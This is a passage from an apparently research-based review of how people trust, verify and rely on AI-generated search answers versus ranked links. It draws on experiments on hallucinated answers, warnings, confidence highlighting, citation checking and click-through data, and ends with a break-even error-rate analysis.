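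On these figures, a slanted list and a slanted box were about equally effective at changing votes. This is the nearest thing to a comparison of equal errors in the two formats, and it doesn't support the idea that a direct answer is much more persuasive. But the figures come from separate experiments with different participants. They also concern opinions about unfamiliar politicians, where no answer is false, and researchers wrote the boxes by hand before language models were in common use. The figures could equally be evidence that the box is the stronger influence, because a couple of sentences in a box did nearly as much as thirty slanted results.

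### Has anyone tested the same falsehood in both forms?

No published experiment appears to have presented the same falsehood in ranked results and in a generated answer and measured how many people believed it in each case. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments in a table, with how each introduced its error. The table describes the car experiment as a comparison with traditional search in which the errors were in the AI answers. Others in the table gave people incorrect AI answers and varied what came with them, such as sources, explanations or expressions of doubt.

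*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 1,222 people received the same answers to general questions, such as what to do on meeting a wolf, in different formats. People read the answer as an encyclopedia page, watched a recording of a chatbot typing it out, or heard it from a voice assistant. Half the answers contained errors. The one about wolves, for example, correctly advised making loud noises but wrongly said this would keep the wolf from noticing you.

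In the first experiment, people were about as good at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones with the chatbot as with the encyclopedia. In the second, they were somewhat worse with the chatbot. In both, they were worse with the voice assistant than with the encyclopedia. Adding the names ChatGPT and Wikipedia to the text made no difference.

Watching an answer appear as if in conversation may therefore make people a little less alert to errors. But an AI Overview looks more like the encyclopedia page, and Anderl and colleagues cite other research in which the difference disappeared once ChatGPT's conversational side was less obvious. An encyclopedia page is also a single text, so this comparison doesn't show how people respond to a list of links, where several sources can agree or disagree.

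In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people, but the 842 in its "traditional search" group saw text from a language model, styled as a Google featured snippet, rather than a list of links. The researchers told them that AI had not written the text. The experiment can show how the AI label affects trust, but not how people respond to a wrong page of results.

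### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would start with yes-or-no questions that have known answers but that most people are unsure about. The correct answer would be "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half, because both search results and people lean towards "yes". For each question, the researchers would write one argument for the correct answer and one for the wrong answer, equal in length and quality.

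They would then randomly assign people to see the false case either in ranked results or in a generated answer above a neutral list. Other groups would see the true case in each format, or no search results. Everyone would answer the question before and after searching and state how sure they were, and they could open the pages. Comparing the two groups that saw the false case would show which format misleads more people. Comparing the groups that saw the true case would show whether that format also informs people better.

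Another group should see the false answer as a featured snippet, with the same wording and position but credited to a named website. If the snippet misled as many people as the generated answer did, the cause would be the answer box rather than the AI.

The experiment would also need to vary the pages that the false answer links to. In one version they would repeat the falsehood, as the pages about eating rocks did, and in another they would contradict it, as the newspaper article about abortion did. Opening a link could correct the error only in the second version, so an experiment that used only one version might give a misleading result for generated answers as a whole.

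Such a trial would need to be larger than most so far. It would need about 390 people in each of the two false groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them, assuming accuracy near 50% and one question per person. The AI Overview experiment had 81 to 92 people per group.

The hardest choice would be how many of the ranked results to make false. A list can contain one wrong page or ten, so the researchers could make either format look worse by choosing that number. It would be better to test several numbers, such as one, three, five and eight, to find out how many wrong results mislead as many people as one wrong generated answer. If a single wrong page at the top were enough, the format would make little difference. If it took eight, an error would be much more dangerous in a generated answer, because search engines probably return one wrong page far more often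 than eight.

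## Does people's trust follow how reliable each one is?

Enock and Margetts found in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) that more people in the UK trust online search than trust AI chatbots. Yet people often follow a generated answer when it is wrong. In the car-buying experiment, all 27 people who ended up with a wrong answer from the AI tool chose the wrong car. Both findings can be true because a person can consider one source less reliable than another and still act on everything it provides.

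### Trusting a source and relying on an answer

Trust can mean a general attitude towards a kind of source, which surveys measure, or a judgement about one particular answer. Reliance differs from both because it is an action, such as buying the weedkiller that an answer recommends.

Suppose a woman thinks that generated answers are right 80% of the time and that a good web page is right 90% of the time. She asks whether a weedkiller is safe for her dog, and a generated answer appears first. She can't tell from the answer whether it is right, but she thinks it probably is, and finding a better page would take five minutes, so she accepts it. If she reasons the same way every time, she will follow every wrong answer she sees, even though she would say in a survey that she trusts search more. A news story that lowered her estimate from 80% to 70% might not change her behaviour.

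Lower stated trust therefore protects people only if it is low enough to make them look elsewhere. Enock and Margetts similarly suggest that people may choose a convenient source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach. A way to tell wrong answers from right ones would help the woman most. This ability is called discrimination, and it can be poor whether a person's general trust is high or low.

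### The same text with and without an AI label

*Human Trust in AI Search* shows how much trust can change when the text stays the same. In March and April 2024, shortly before Google launched AI Overviews, Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans answers that the test version had given to nine queries. Five queries were about policy disputes, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime, and the other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults, and climate change.

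People rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. People also rated how willing they would be to share each answer with a friend.

One group saw plain text with an AI label. Another saw the same text in the style of a featured snippet and was told that AI had not created it. Four more groups saw the AI-labelled text with an added feature, such as links or coloured highlighting. The table gives the differences in points on the seven-point scales.

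| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search label instead of AI label | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links to references instead of none | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad link instead of all valid links | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Confidence highlighting instead of none | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only low confidence highlighted, instead of both low and high | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Few users found such answers helpful, instead of most | −0.21 | −0.29 |
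| Google's explanation of the feature instead of none | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust generated search less than traditional search, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference is tiny, and their main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. When they reassigned people to groups at random 500 times as a check, 27% of the trials produced a difference in trust at least as large as the real one. The difference in willingness to share held up, so people may be more cautious about passing on AI text than about believing it.

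The result for links is stronger. Adding links raised trust, and people gave almost the same rating to an answer with one broken or irrelevant link as to an answer whose links were all valid. But since only one link was bad, someone who tried a different one would have found nothing wrong.

Two of the nine answers also contained real mistakes that Google's system had made. The answer about fighting inflation listed higher government spending and lower taxes, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Adding links made people trust this answer more, even though one of them led to evidence of the mistake.

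Green highlighting meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. One version had both colours and the other only orange, so the study didn't isolate the effect of green. Li and Aral nevertheless write that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence it shows is high or low. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the figures in the table imply that the mixed version barely changed trust, while orange alone lowered it by about a third of a point. Some of that loss of trust was probably deserved, because the researchers had put orange on claims for which they found conflicting evidence.

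The helpfulness scores were random numbers, so an answer that had supposedly pleased 80% of users was no better than one that had supposedly pleased 20%. People still trusted the answer with the higher score more.

Li and Aral varied the labels but not the answers, so their experiment can't show whether people trust true answers more than false ones. The small effect of the label also can't explain why people say in surveys that they trust search more, since they are probably comparing different content as well as different names.

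### Who says they trust what

Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Each person rated six sources on two of six topics. The share who trusted chatbots at least somewhat was 63% on elections, 67% on health, 69% on legal matters, 70% on climate change and 71% on public services. It was 38% for advice on personal relationships.

On every topic, people trusted chatbots less than experts or online search, but more than newspapers, television and social media. This ranking is odd because chatbots and search engines take much of their material from news sites. People seem to credit the service that delivers the information rather than whoever produced it. Trust in "Google / Other search" may also have included trust in generated answers, since many results pages already had an AI Overview at the top by then.

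People's trust in chatbots hardly varied by topic, except for relationships. If chatbots were much more reliable on some subjects than on others, trust that followed reliability would vary too. But asking whether people trust a source "somewhat" is too vague to show how often they expect it to be right.

Regular use was the best predictor of trust. On each topic, people who used chatbots at least weekly had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of trusting them. They may have learned from experience that the answers are usually right, or they may have used chatbots more because they already trusted them. The participants were volunteers on a survey website, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC in 2026. Trust is probably lower in the whole population than in this sample.

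*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) asked 500 US adults how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and using traditional search, described to them as a ranked list of existing pages, for five kinds of health task. Emotional companionship was the only task for which people preferred the chatbot in every version of the experiment. The chatbot fared worst against search for medical questions.

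Participants also answered two questions testing their knowledge of language models. Among those who had seen only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes, the people with the lowest scores trusted chatbots most and were the most confident that they knew when to rely on one. This is a reason not to treat confidence as a sign of good judgement, though it doesn't show who would spot a chatbot's mistake.

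Personal experience of errors doesn't always lower trust either. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), 49% of 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, said false output had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. Some of those who lost trust seem to have done so during the survey, after seeing an example. One participant trusted the information completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. An answer is equally accurate however much depends on it, so this person was describing when to rely on an answer. That is a sensible policy as long as people recognise which questions are important.

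### Detail, tone and explanations

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI response and then rated them again. Some responses were detailed, with at least two citations, two facts and two statistics. Others were brief, with one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. The tone of each response was hedged (e.g. "I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic (e.g. "undoubtedly").

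A neutral tone was the most persuasive, moving people an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position, compared with 13.2 for an emphatic tone and 10.6 for a hedged one. Among hedged responses, extra detail added about 3.7 points and made the odds of changing sides about 2.4 times as high. Emphatic responses were not clearly better than hedged ones at getting people to change sides. Language models usually wrote in the neutral tone unless Wu and colleagues told them to use another.

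In the factual part of this experiment, the AI was always right, and persuasion raised people's accuracy from 63% to 80%. The experiment doesn't show that detail makes people accept errors, although readers who can't recognise an error have little reason to resist it.

Detail is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right, because each extra statement could be wrong. Citations didn't distinguish the better answers in Agnoli's study of health questions either. Wu and colleagues increased citations, facts and statistics together, so their results don't show how much each citation adds.

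The effect of explanations is harder to judge, because a good one might reveal a mistake. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

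| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |
| A summary of the model's working | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The model's full working | 75% | 54% | 21 points |

The gap measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts every answer or rejects every answer. When people were given no explanation, they could barely tell the difference.

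Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but other formats also appeared to help in their data. A summary of the working led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the full working produced as large a gap between the two acceptance rates as the two-sided arguments did. The one-sided argument is the clearest case of persuasion without enough information, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points but also raised acceptance of wrong ones by 4. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

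People's feeling that they understood an answer was a poor indicator of whether it was correct. When they found the model's full working helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong. They judged answers more accurately when they found the working unhelpful.

These were exam problems, and people couldn't look anything up. Si and colleagues' experiment was closer to search. Two-sided arguments also made people less likely to follow wrong answers there, but reading the source passages worked at least as well overall.

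### Do rank and publisher work any better?

The Covid experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed that rank has more effect on which results people open than on which ones they trust. But in the experiment by Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, featured snippets raised trust even when they were wrong, so an answer box can attract undeserved trust without being AI-generated.

A publisher's name should be a better cue, because publishers differ in how careful they are, but two findings suggest that people may not use it well. In the experiments by Anderl and colleagues, naming ChatGPT or Wikipedia as the source did not affect how well readers spotted errors. In the UK survey, people trusted search engines more than the newspapers whose articles those engines often list.

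Still, the names help people learn which sites to trust. A gardener who finds that one site keeps recommending its own products can avoid that site next time. Someone who finds a mistake in an AI Overview can trust AI Overviews less overall, but they will then discount the good answers as much as the bad.

### Warnings that apply to every answer

A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help people tell them apart. It can help only if it makes people check answers or stop using AI for questions it handles badly.

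Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are right and that a reader accepts them all. A strong warning makes him reject half of them at random, so he avoids five wrong answers but also loses 45 right ones. If he instead rejected only the answers that a better system flagged, he might avoid six wrong answers and lose four right ones. He would look more cautious in a survey after the strong warning, even though the flags would leave him better informed.

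Short general warnings don't seem to lower trust much. *A new future of information retrieval?* (Hoem and Ervik, 2025) describes a survey experiment in which people considered Google more reliable than ChatGPT. Pointing out that ChatGPT itself carries a warning about incorrect information had no measurable effect on trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that people generally found AI content credible even when it carried a disclaimer. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. Others appeared to ignore the warnings as routine text.

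In Li and Aral's experiment, Google's explanation of generated answers listed misinterpretation and bias among their weaknesses, but also included praise for the quality of the web results behind them. The explanation made no difference to trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

Zhou and colleagues found that detailed warnings lower trust. In their experiment, 116 people saw only the standard notice, while 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card described one risk, gave an example of a bad reply to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect of about 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of why language models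 make these mistakes had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

The cards also reduced people's preference for chatbots over search by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, both for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They had no clear effect on the preference for chatbots as companions. The warnings therefore lowered trust selectively, mainly for some of the uses where a factual mistake could hurt people.

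However, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence in that decision was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants often wrote that they should be careful or verify important information, but rarely said what they would verify or how. People who knew more about language models became more confident after reading the cards, while people who don't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident.

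Zhou and colleagues describe the loss of trust as a correction, partly because it brought the trust of people who knew little about AI closer to that of people who knew more. This assumes that the better-informed group had the right level of trust. Nobody in the experiment had to tell good medical answers from bad ones, so the lower ratings could reflect better judgement or just more suspicion.

Warnings on ordinary results can have the same weakness, like the banner that made people trust accurate results about Covid less.

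### Pointing to the part that may be wrong

The second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues tested a warning that appeared only where the model's confidence was low. They recruited 120 people to choose between pairs of SUVs, as in the first experiment, but this time everyone used an AI tool. It ran on GPT-3, an older model that gave a probability for each piece of text it produced. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw measurements highlighted in red if their probability was 50% or less. A third group saw the same red highlighting, plus green on the other measurements.

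The first two choices were easy, and all three groups did well on them. In the third, the tool's first answer was likely to contain a wrong figure.

| Highlighting | Correct on the hard choice | Average reliability rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 4.1 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.8 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 |

Highlighting doubled the share of people who chose correctly but hardly changed ratings of the tool's reliability. By contrast, the risk cards lowered stated trust without making people surer about when to rely on a chatbot. To choose correctly, people needed to know which figure to doubt, but they didn't need to think less of the tool as a whole.

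People who saw the highlighting mostly used it as a reason to ask again. Among those who began with a full comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second choice, when the first answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did on the third. In the group without highlighting, 19 people began with a full comparison on both choices, and only two of them asked a follow-up on either. All 19 got the second choice right and the third one wrong.

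The researchers made conditions close to ideal by giving the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair of cars. Red highlighting therefore tended to appear where there was an error, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. Even so, more than 40% of the people with highlighting chose the wrong car. A real system may flag a correct figure or repeat the same mistake when asked again.

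Whether this would work in a search engine depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Spatharioti and colleagues cite research in which models' confidence was not always well calibrated, particularly in complex contexts. The probability also measures only how likely the model was to produce those words, not whether they are true. If the source page is wrong, as it was for the advice about eating rocks, the model may copy the error with high confidence, and green highlighting would make it more convincing. In that case, colours that show whether other pages agree, like those in Li and Aral's experiment, would be more useful, provided that the other pages were right.

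Another possibility is to let people see when an answer contradicts itself. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies and sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. Li and Aral found that links raised trust whether or not the links were valid, but they measured how people rated an answer, while Kim and colleagues measured whether people relied on it. Both findings can be true, because a link can make an answer look better to people who don't open it and still help those who do.

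Inconsistencies are a promising cue because two contradictory statements can't both be true. A search engine could generate several answers to the same query and point out where they disagree. This might have exposed the false claims about Wolf River Electric, since different searches gave different versions of the supposed lawsuit. This method would not catch an error that the model repeats every time.

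## Do people check generated answers less than search results?

A field experiment has shown that AI Overviews cause people to open fewer web pages. It is harder to tell how much checking this removes, because many of the lost clicks would not have been made to check an answer, and many people who see only links don't open a page either.

### Two kinds of checking

Suppose a woman searches for a weedkiller that is safe for dogs and gets a list of links. She has to open a page, or at least read some snippets, to get an answer. If she opens two pages and they disagree, she has a reason for doubt even though she wasn't trying to check anything.

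When a generated answer comes first, the question seems settled before the user opens a page. Checking the answer is then a separate task. The user has to suspect that it could be wrong, choose a link, find the relevant passage and compare the two. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that users have to decide consciously which answers need verification.

Links in AI answers also serve a different purpose from links in search results. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) note in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* that an AI system selects references to support its own answer. A reader can ignore those references and still have an answer.

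### Hiding AI Overviews for two weeks

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 people chosen at random, the extension also removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of the people in these two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

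The latest version of the paper, from June 2026, covers 68,089 searches by these two groups, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing. About 41% of the searches brought up an AI Overview, or would have without the extension. The table shows the results for those searches, excluding clicks on advertisements.

| | With AI Overview | AI Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
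| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |

The overview cut clicks by 39.8% and made searches 34.5% more likely to end without a click. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that they didn't otherwise differ. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the researchers also swapped the groups after the two weeks and got consistent results.

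The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of query. The effect was clear in searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, but not in searches for a particular website or something to buy, where the samples were much smaller.

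Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews divert traffic from publishers without measurably improving search for users. However, people gave their ratings at the end of the two weeks, and Agarwal told Seufert that they may have forgotten small gains in convenience. The experiment also did not measure whether either group ended up with correct answers, and the ratings can't show this because someone who unknowingly accepts a wrong answer has no reason to be dissatisfied.

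A third group of 295 people got Google's AI Mode for every search. Many dropped out or found ways around it, so those who stayed may not be typical. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual, counting searches with and without overviews. The AI Mode users were also much less satisfied.

### What Pew's browsing data can and can't show

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier and widely quoted study, covers 900 American adults who let an app track their browsing in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They opened a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without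 one.

These figures can't show that the summaries caused the difference, because Google chose which searches got a summary. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks what year a film came out may not need to open a web page, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its site. These two people would click at different rates even without summaries.

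Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. The gap remained, though it was smaller for longer queries. The researchers still make no causal claim, because two queries of the same length and form can require very different amounts of reading.

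Pew also had to reconstruct what people saw by repeating their searches in April, by which time Google may have added or dropped some summaries. Random mismatches would tend to make the gap look smaller than it was. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, so the 1% figure may be slightly too low.

Google dismissed the Pew study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The later experiment removes the main doubt because people were randomly assigned to see the overviews or not, and its result is similar. The share of searches with any click fell by about two-fifths in the experiment, from 46% to 27%, and was lower by nearly half in Pew's study. Links inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report.

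### Is a lost click a lost check?

The experiment implies that, out of 100 searches that trigger an AI Overview, people would open a page in 46 if the overview were hidden and in 27 if it were shown. The overview prevents a page visit in about 19 searches. It also reduces checking only if people would have used those pages to check the answer.

Some people would have opened a page only to get the answer. The first page someone opens from a list of links is usually where the answer comes from, so opening it doesn't yet check anything. Others may have already known the answer and wanted a reminder, such as the spelling of a name, which they could recognise on sight.

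In the other 54 searches, people open no results even when they have only links. Some of them probably decide from the snippets. This can be a kind of check, because snippets from ten websites may agree or disagree. Click counts don't record this, or whether people with an overview still read the snippets below it.

If checking means consulting a second source, it was uncommon with ordinary search results too. Without overviews, people clicked in 46 of every 100 searches and made 62 clicks in total, so they opened a second page in at most about 16. With overviews, they opened a page in 27 of every 100 searches, and that page was a second source for anyone who had read the overview first. By this definition, people might check more often when there is an overview.

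That is the most favourable way to read the figures. Some of the 27 may have skipped the overview, and people with links may compare pages over several searches. The overview's mistake may also have come from the first link, in which case the second account is not independent.

There is also evidence that the lost visits involved real reading. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the pages they opened, how often they left within ten seconds, or how often they pressed the back button. This doesn't support the July 2025 claim by Google's John Mueller that clicks from pages with AI Overviews are "of higher quality", which would make sense if overviews mainly removed visits that people didn't need.

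Reading a page can expose an error even when the reader isn't looking for one, because the page may give a date, author or exception that the overview left out. People lose this protection whether the overview is right or wrong, as they did in the medical experiment by Bink, Risius and colleagues.

People could also check by searching again. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on the number of searches. In the April version of their paper, people with overviews made 98 searches each over the two weeks, about 5 more than people without them. That difference has a margin of error of about 17 either way, so people with overviews could still have made a fair number of extra searches to check answers.

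Follow-up searches did become more common on the Washington Post's website. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's archive in autumn 2024. Some saw an AI answer above the ordinary results, with links to up to five articles. The table shows how the AI answer changed what readers did next.

| Next step after a search | Change with AI answer |
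|---|---|
| Opened an ordinary result | −21 percentage points |
| Opened an article cited in the answer | +14 points |
| Searched again without opening an article | +11 points |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | −5 points |

Clicks on the articles cited in the answer made up for two-thirds of the lost clicks on ordinary results, and those articles are the ones a careful reader would check. So although people mostly ignore citations on Google, they don't do so everywhere. But these were readers of one newspaper searching its own articles, and they may have opened the cited ones to read the news rather than to check the answer. Lee and colleagues point out that readers who click may want more detail or may be verifying the answer, while those who don't may be satisfied or may have lost interest.

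AI Overviews probably make people less likely to see a page that would expose an error. But the 40% fall in clicks is a poor estimate of the fall in deliberate checking, which few people seem to have done in the first place.

### How often people inspect citations

Some experiments have measured checking more directly. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. About two-thirds of them got answers with one or five citations, and could see a citation's web address by hovering over it. This group checked citations on 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 42% of them checked at least one.

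Citations raised people's trust in an answer even when the researchers had taken them at random from other people's questions. People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Doubt may have led them to check, or finding an irrelevant link may have made them doubt the answer.

If people check answers because they already doubt them, a low rate of checking could still catch many errors, provided wrong answers look more doubtful than right ones. Other experiments, such as Si and colleagues', suggest that wrong answers often don't look more doubtful.

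The layout of the sources affects how people inspect them. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to write short essays on disputed policies with the help of an AI search tool. Some saw cards next to or below the answer, each showing a source's title, its website and a short extract. They moved the mouse over these cards about 25 times on average, though some of those movements were probably the pointer crossing the screen. In layouts that hid the cards until people asked for them, the average was 4 or 5.

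People rarely clicked in any layout, averaging between 0.32 and 0.85 clicks each over the whole task. They clicked least in the layout that showed a preview card when they pointed at a citation. They may have read the preview instead of opening the page, much as people do with snippets in a list of links. A preview can help someone recognise a publisher, but its short extract may not include the sentence that confirms or contradicts the answer.

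Even people told to judge an answer's accuracy may not open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, and the students clicked on only about 12% of them. This is only weak evidence about how people check unfamiliar claims, because there were so few students and the questions covered familiar topics, such as why leaves change colour in autumn.

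### What helps someone who does check

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check when they have to. They gave 162 Americans 15 details, such as the location of a study, that an AI system had taken from three articles about threatened animals. They made about 30% of the details wrong, for example by giving Canada as the location of a Scottish study.

Each person judged the details using one of three aids: the full article, which they could search; the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer; or an explanation written by a language model. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the rows above, assuming that exactly 30% of the details were wrong.

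| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. People given the explanation accepted nearly every answer and missed most of the errors. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups and trusted the AI's answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people given the full article.

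The paragraphs seem to be the best aid for catching errors quickly, although people who had them also rejected more correct answers. For complicated details, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. For simple details, the aid made no clear difference.

How useful each aid is also depends on how common errors are. If only 9% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged about 93% correctly with the explanation, 89% with the full article and 84% with the paragraphs. They would have scored 91% by accepting every answer. When errors are rare, careful checking can lower people's overall scores because they reject some right answers. It may still be worthwhile if missing an error could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose.

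The explanations may have been unusually misleading because the researchers told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes wrote that an answer was wrong despite this instruction. Irons and colleagues also left out articles for which people hardly used the aid, so their results describe people who did use it. Outside the laboratory, the closest equivalent to the explanation is probably asking a chatbot whether its answer is correct. This is quicker than opening a source but seems a weak way to find a mistake.

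### Why a check can fail

A reader who opens a cited page may not find the claim there, as often happened with the detailed health questions in Agnoli and colleagues' study. She has to read the whole page to be sure the claim is missing, and even then another cited page may contain it. Some links don't open a page, and Ouyang and Narechania had to allow for missing pages and invented references when they scored the sources.

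Checking all 13 or so claims in an average AI Overview would also take about ten minutes at the speed of the people who had the full article, and probably longer if the claims came from several pages. Most people will check one or two claims, if any, and those may not include the wrong one.

Searching a page for a number is faster than reading it but can give false reassurance. The figures in Memon and West's abortion example do appear in the cited article, so a reader would have had to read the surrounding sentences to discover the mistake.

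The cited page may also be wrong, as it was for the advice to eat rocks. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared six AI search engines with two conventional ones on 55,936 queries and found that the AI engines' sources were no more credible. Looking further doesn't always help either. In Aslett and colleagues' experiments, searching online made people more likely to believe false news stories.

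## Does being right more often make up for being believed when wrong?

People readily follow wrong generated answers and seldom check them, but they also follow right ones, which are far more common. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi's test didn't show whether people end up with more correct information than they would have had without AI Overviews. Answering that requires knowing how often the generated answers are wrong, how often people believe the wrong ones, and how well people do with links instead.

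### The break-even error rate

Let *b* be the share of people who get a question right using links alone, *r* the share who get it right after seeing a right generated answer, *w* the share who get it right despite seeing a wrong one, and *p* the share of generated answers that are wrong. (In the formula for expected harm, *b* had a different meaning, the share of readers who believe an error.) Generated answers leave more people right than links do when

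(1 − p) × r + p × w > b

Solving for *p* gives the break-even error rate:

break-even p = (r − b) / (r − w)

People do better on average with generated answers if those answers are wrong less often than this fraction. The numerator is how much better people do with a right answer than with what they would have found for themselves. The denominator is the gap between how well people do after seeing a right answer and after seeing a wrong one, so it grows as people follow the answers more closely.

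If everyone followed every answer, *r* would be 1, *w* would be 0, and the break-even rate would be 1 − *b*, the share of people who go wrong with links. The answers would then only have to be wrong less often than people using links are, so even complete trust isn't in itself a reason to prefer links.

### The same error rate, two verdicts

In the car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, *r* was 95.3%, *b* was 92.3%, and *w* was 0 because nobody who ended up with a wrong answer chose the right car. The break-even error rate is therefore (0.953 − 0.923) / (0.953 − 0), or about 3%. AI Overviews got 9% of Oumi's questions wrong in February. If people followed a tool with that error rate as closely as they did in the experiment, 86.7% of them would choose the right car, compared with 92.3% using links.

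The medical experiment by Bink and colleagues leads to the opposite conclusion. With links alone, 65.9% of people were right, compared with 43.2% when a wrong AI Overview appeared above the links. Nobody was shown a correct overview, so *r*, the share of people who would be right after seeing one, is a guess. If *r* were 90%, the break-even error rate would be (0.90 − 0.659) / (0.90 − 0.432), or about 51%. If 9% of overviews were wrong, the same *r* would mean 85.8% of people were right, about 20 points more than with links alone.

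In the car experiment, a right answer raised the chance of choosing correctly by 3 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 92, so it takes about 31 right answers to make up for one wrong one. At an error rate of 9%, there are only about ten right answers for each wrong one. For the medical questions, a right overview would add 24 points and a wrong one takes away 23, so one right answer makes up for a wrong one.

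The video experiment by Møller and colleagues is a third case, although its baseline is people who had videos rather than links. The figures below for long videos are estimates based on the paper's breakdown of who watched and who was right.

| | Cars | Medical questions | Long videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI (b) | 92.3% | 65.9% | 76% |
| Right with a right answer (r) | 95.3% | 90% (assumed) | 88% |
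| Right with a wrong answer (w) | 0% | 43.2% | 41% |
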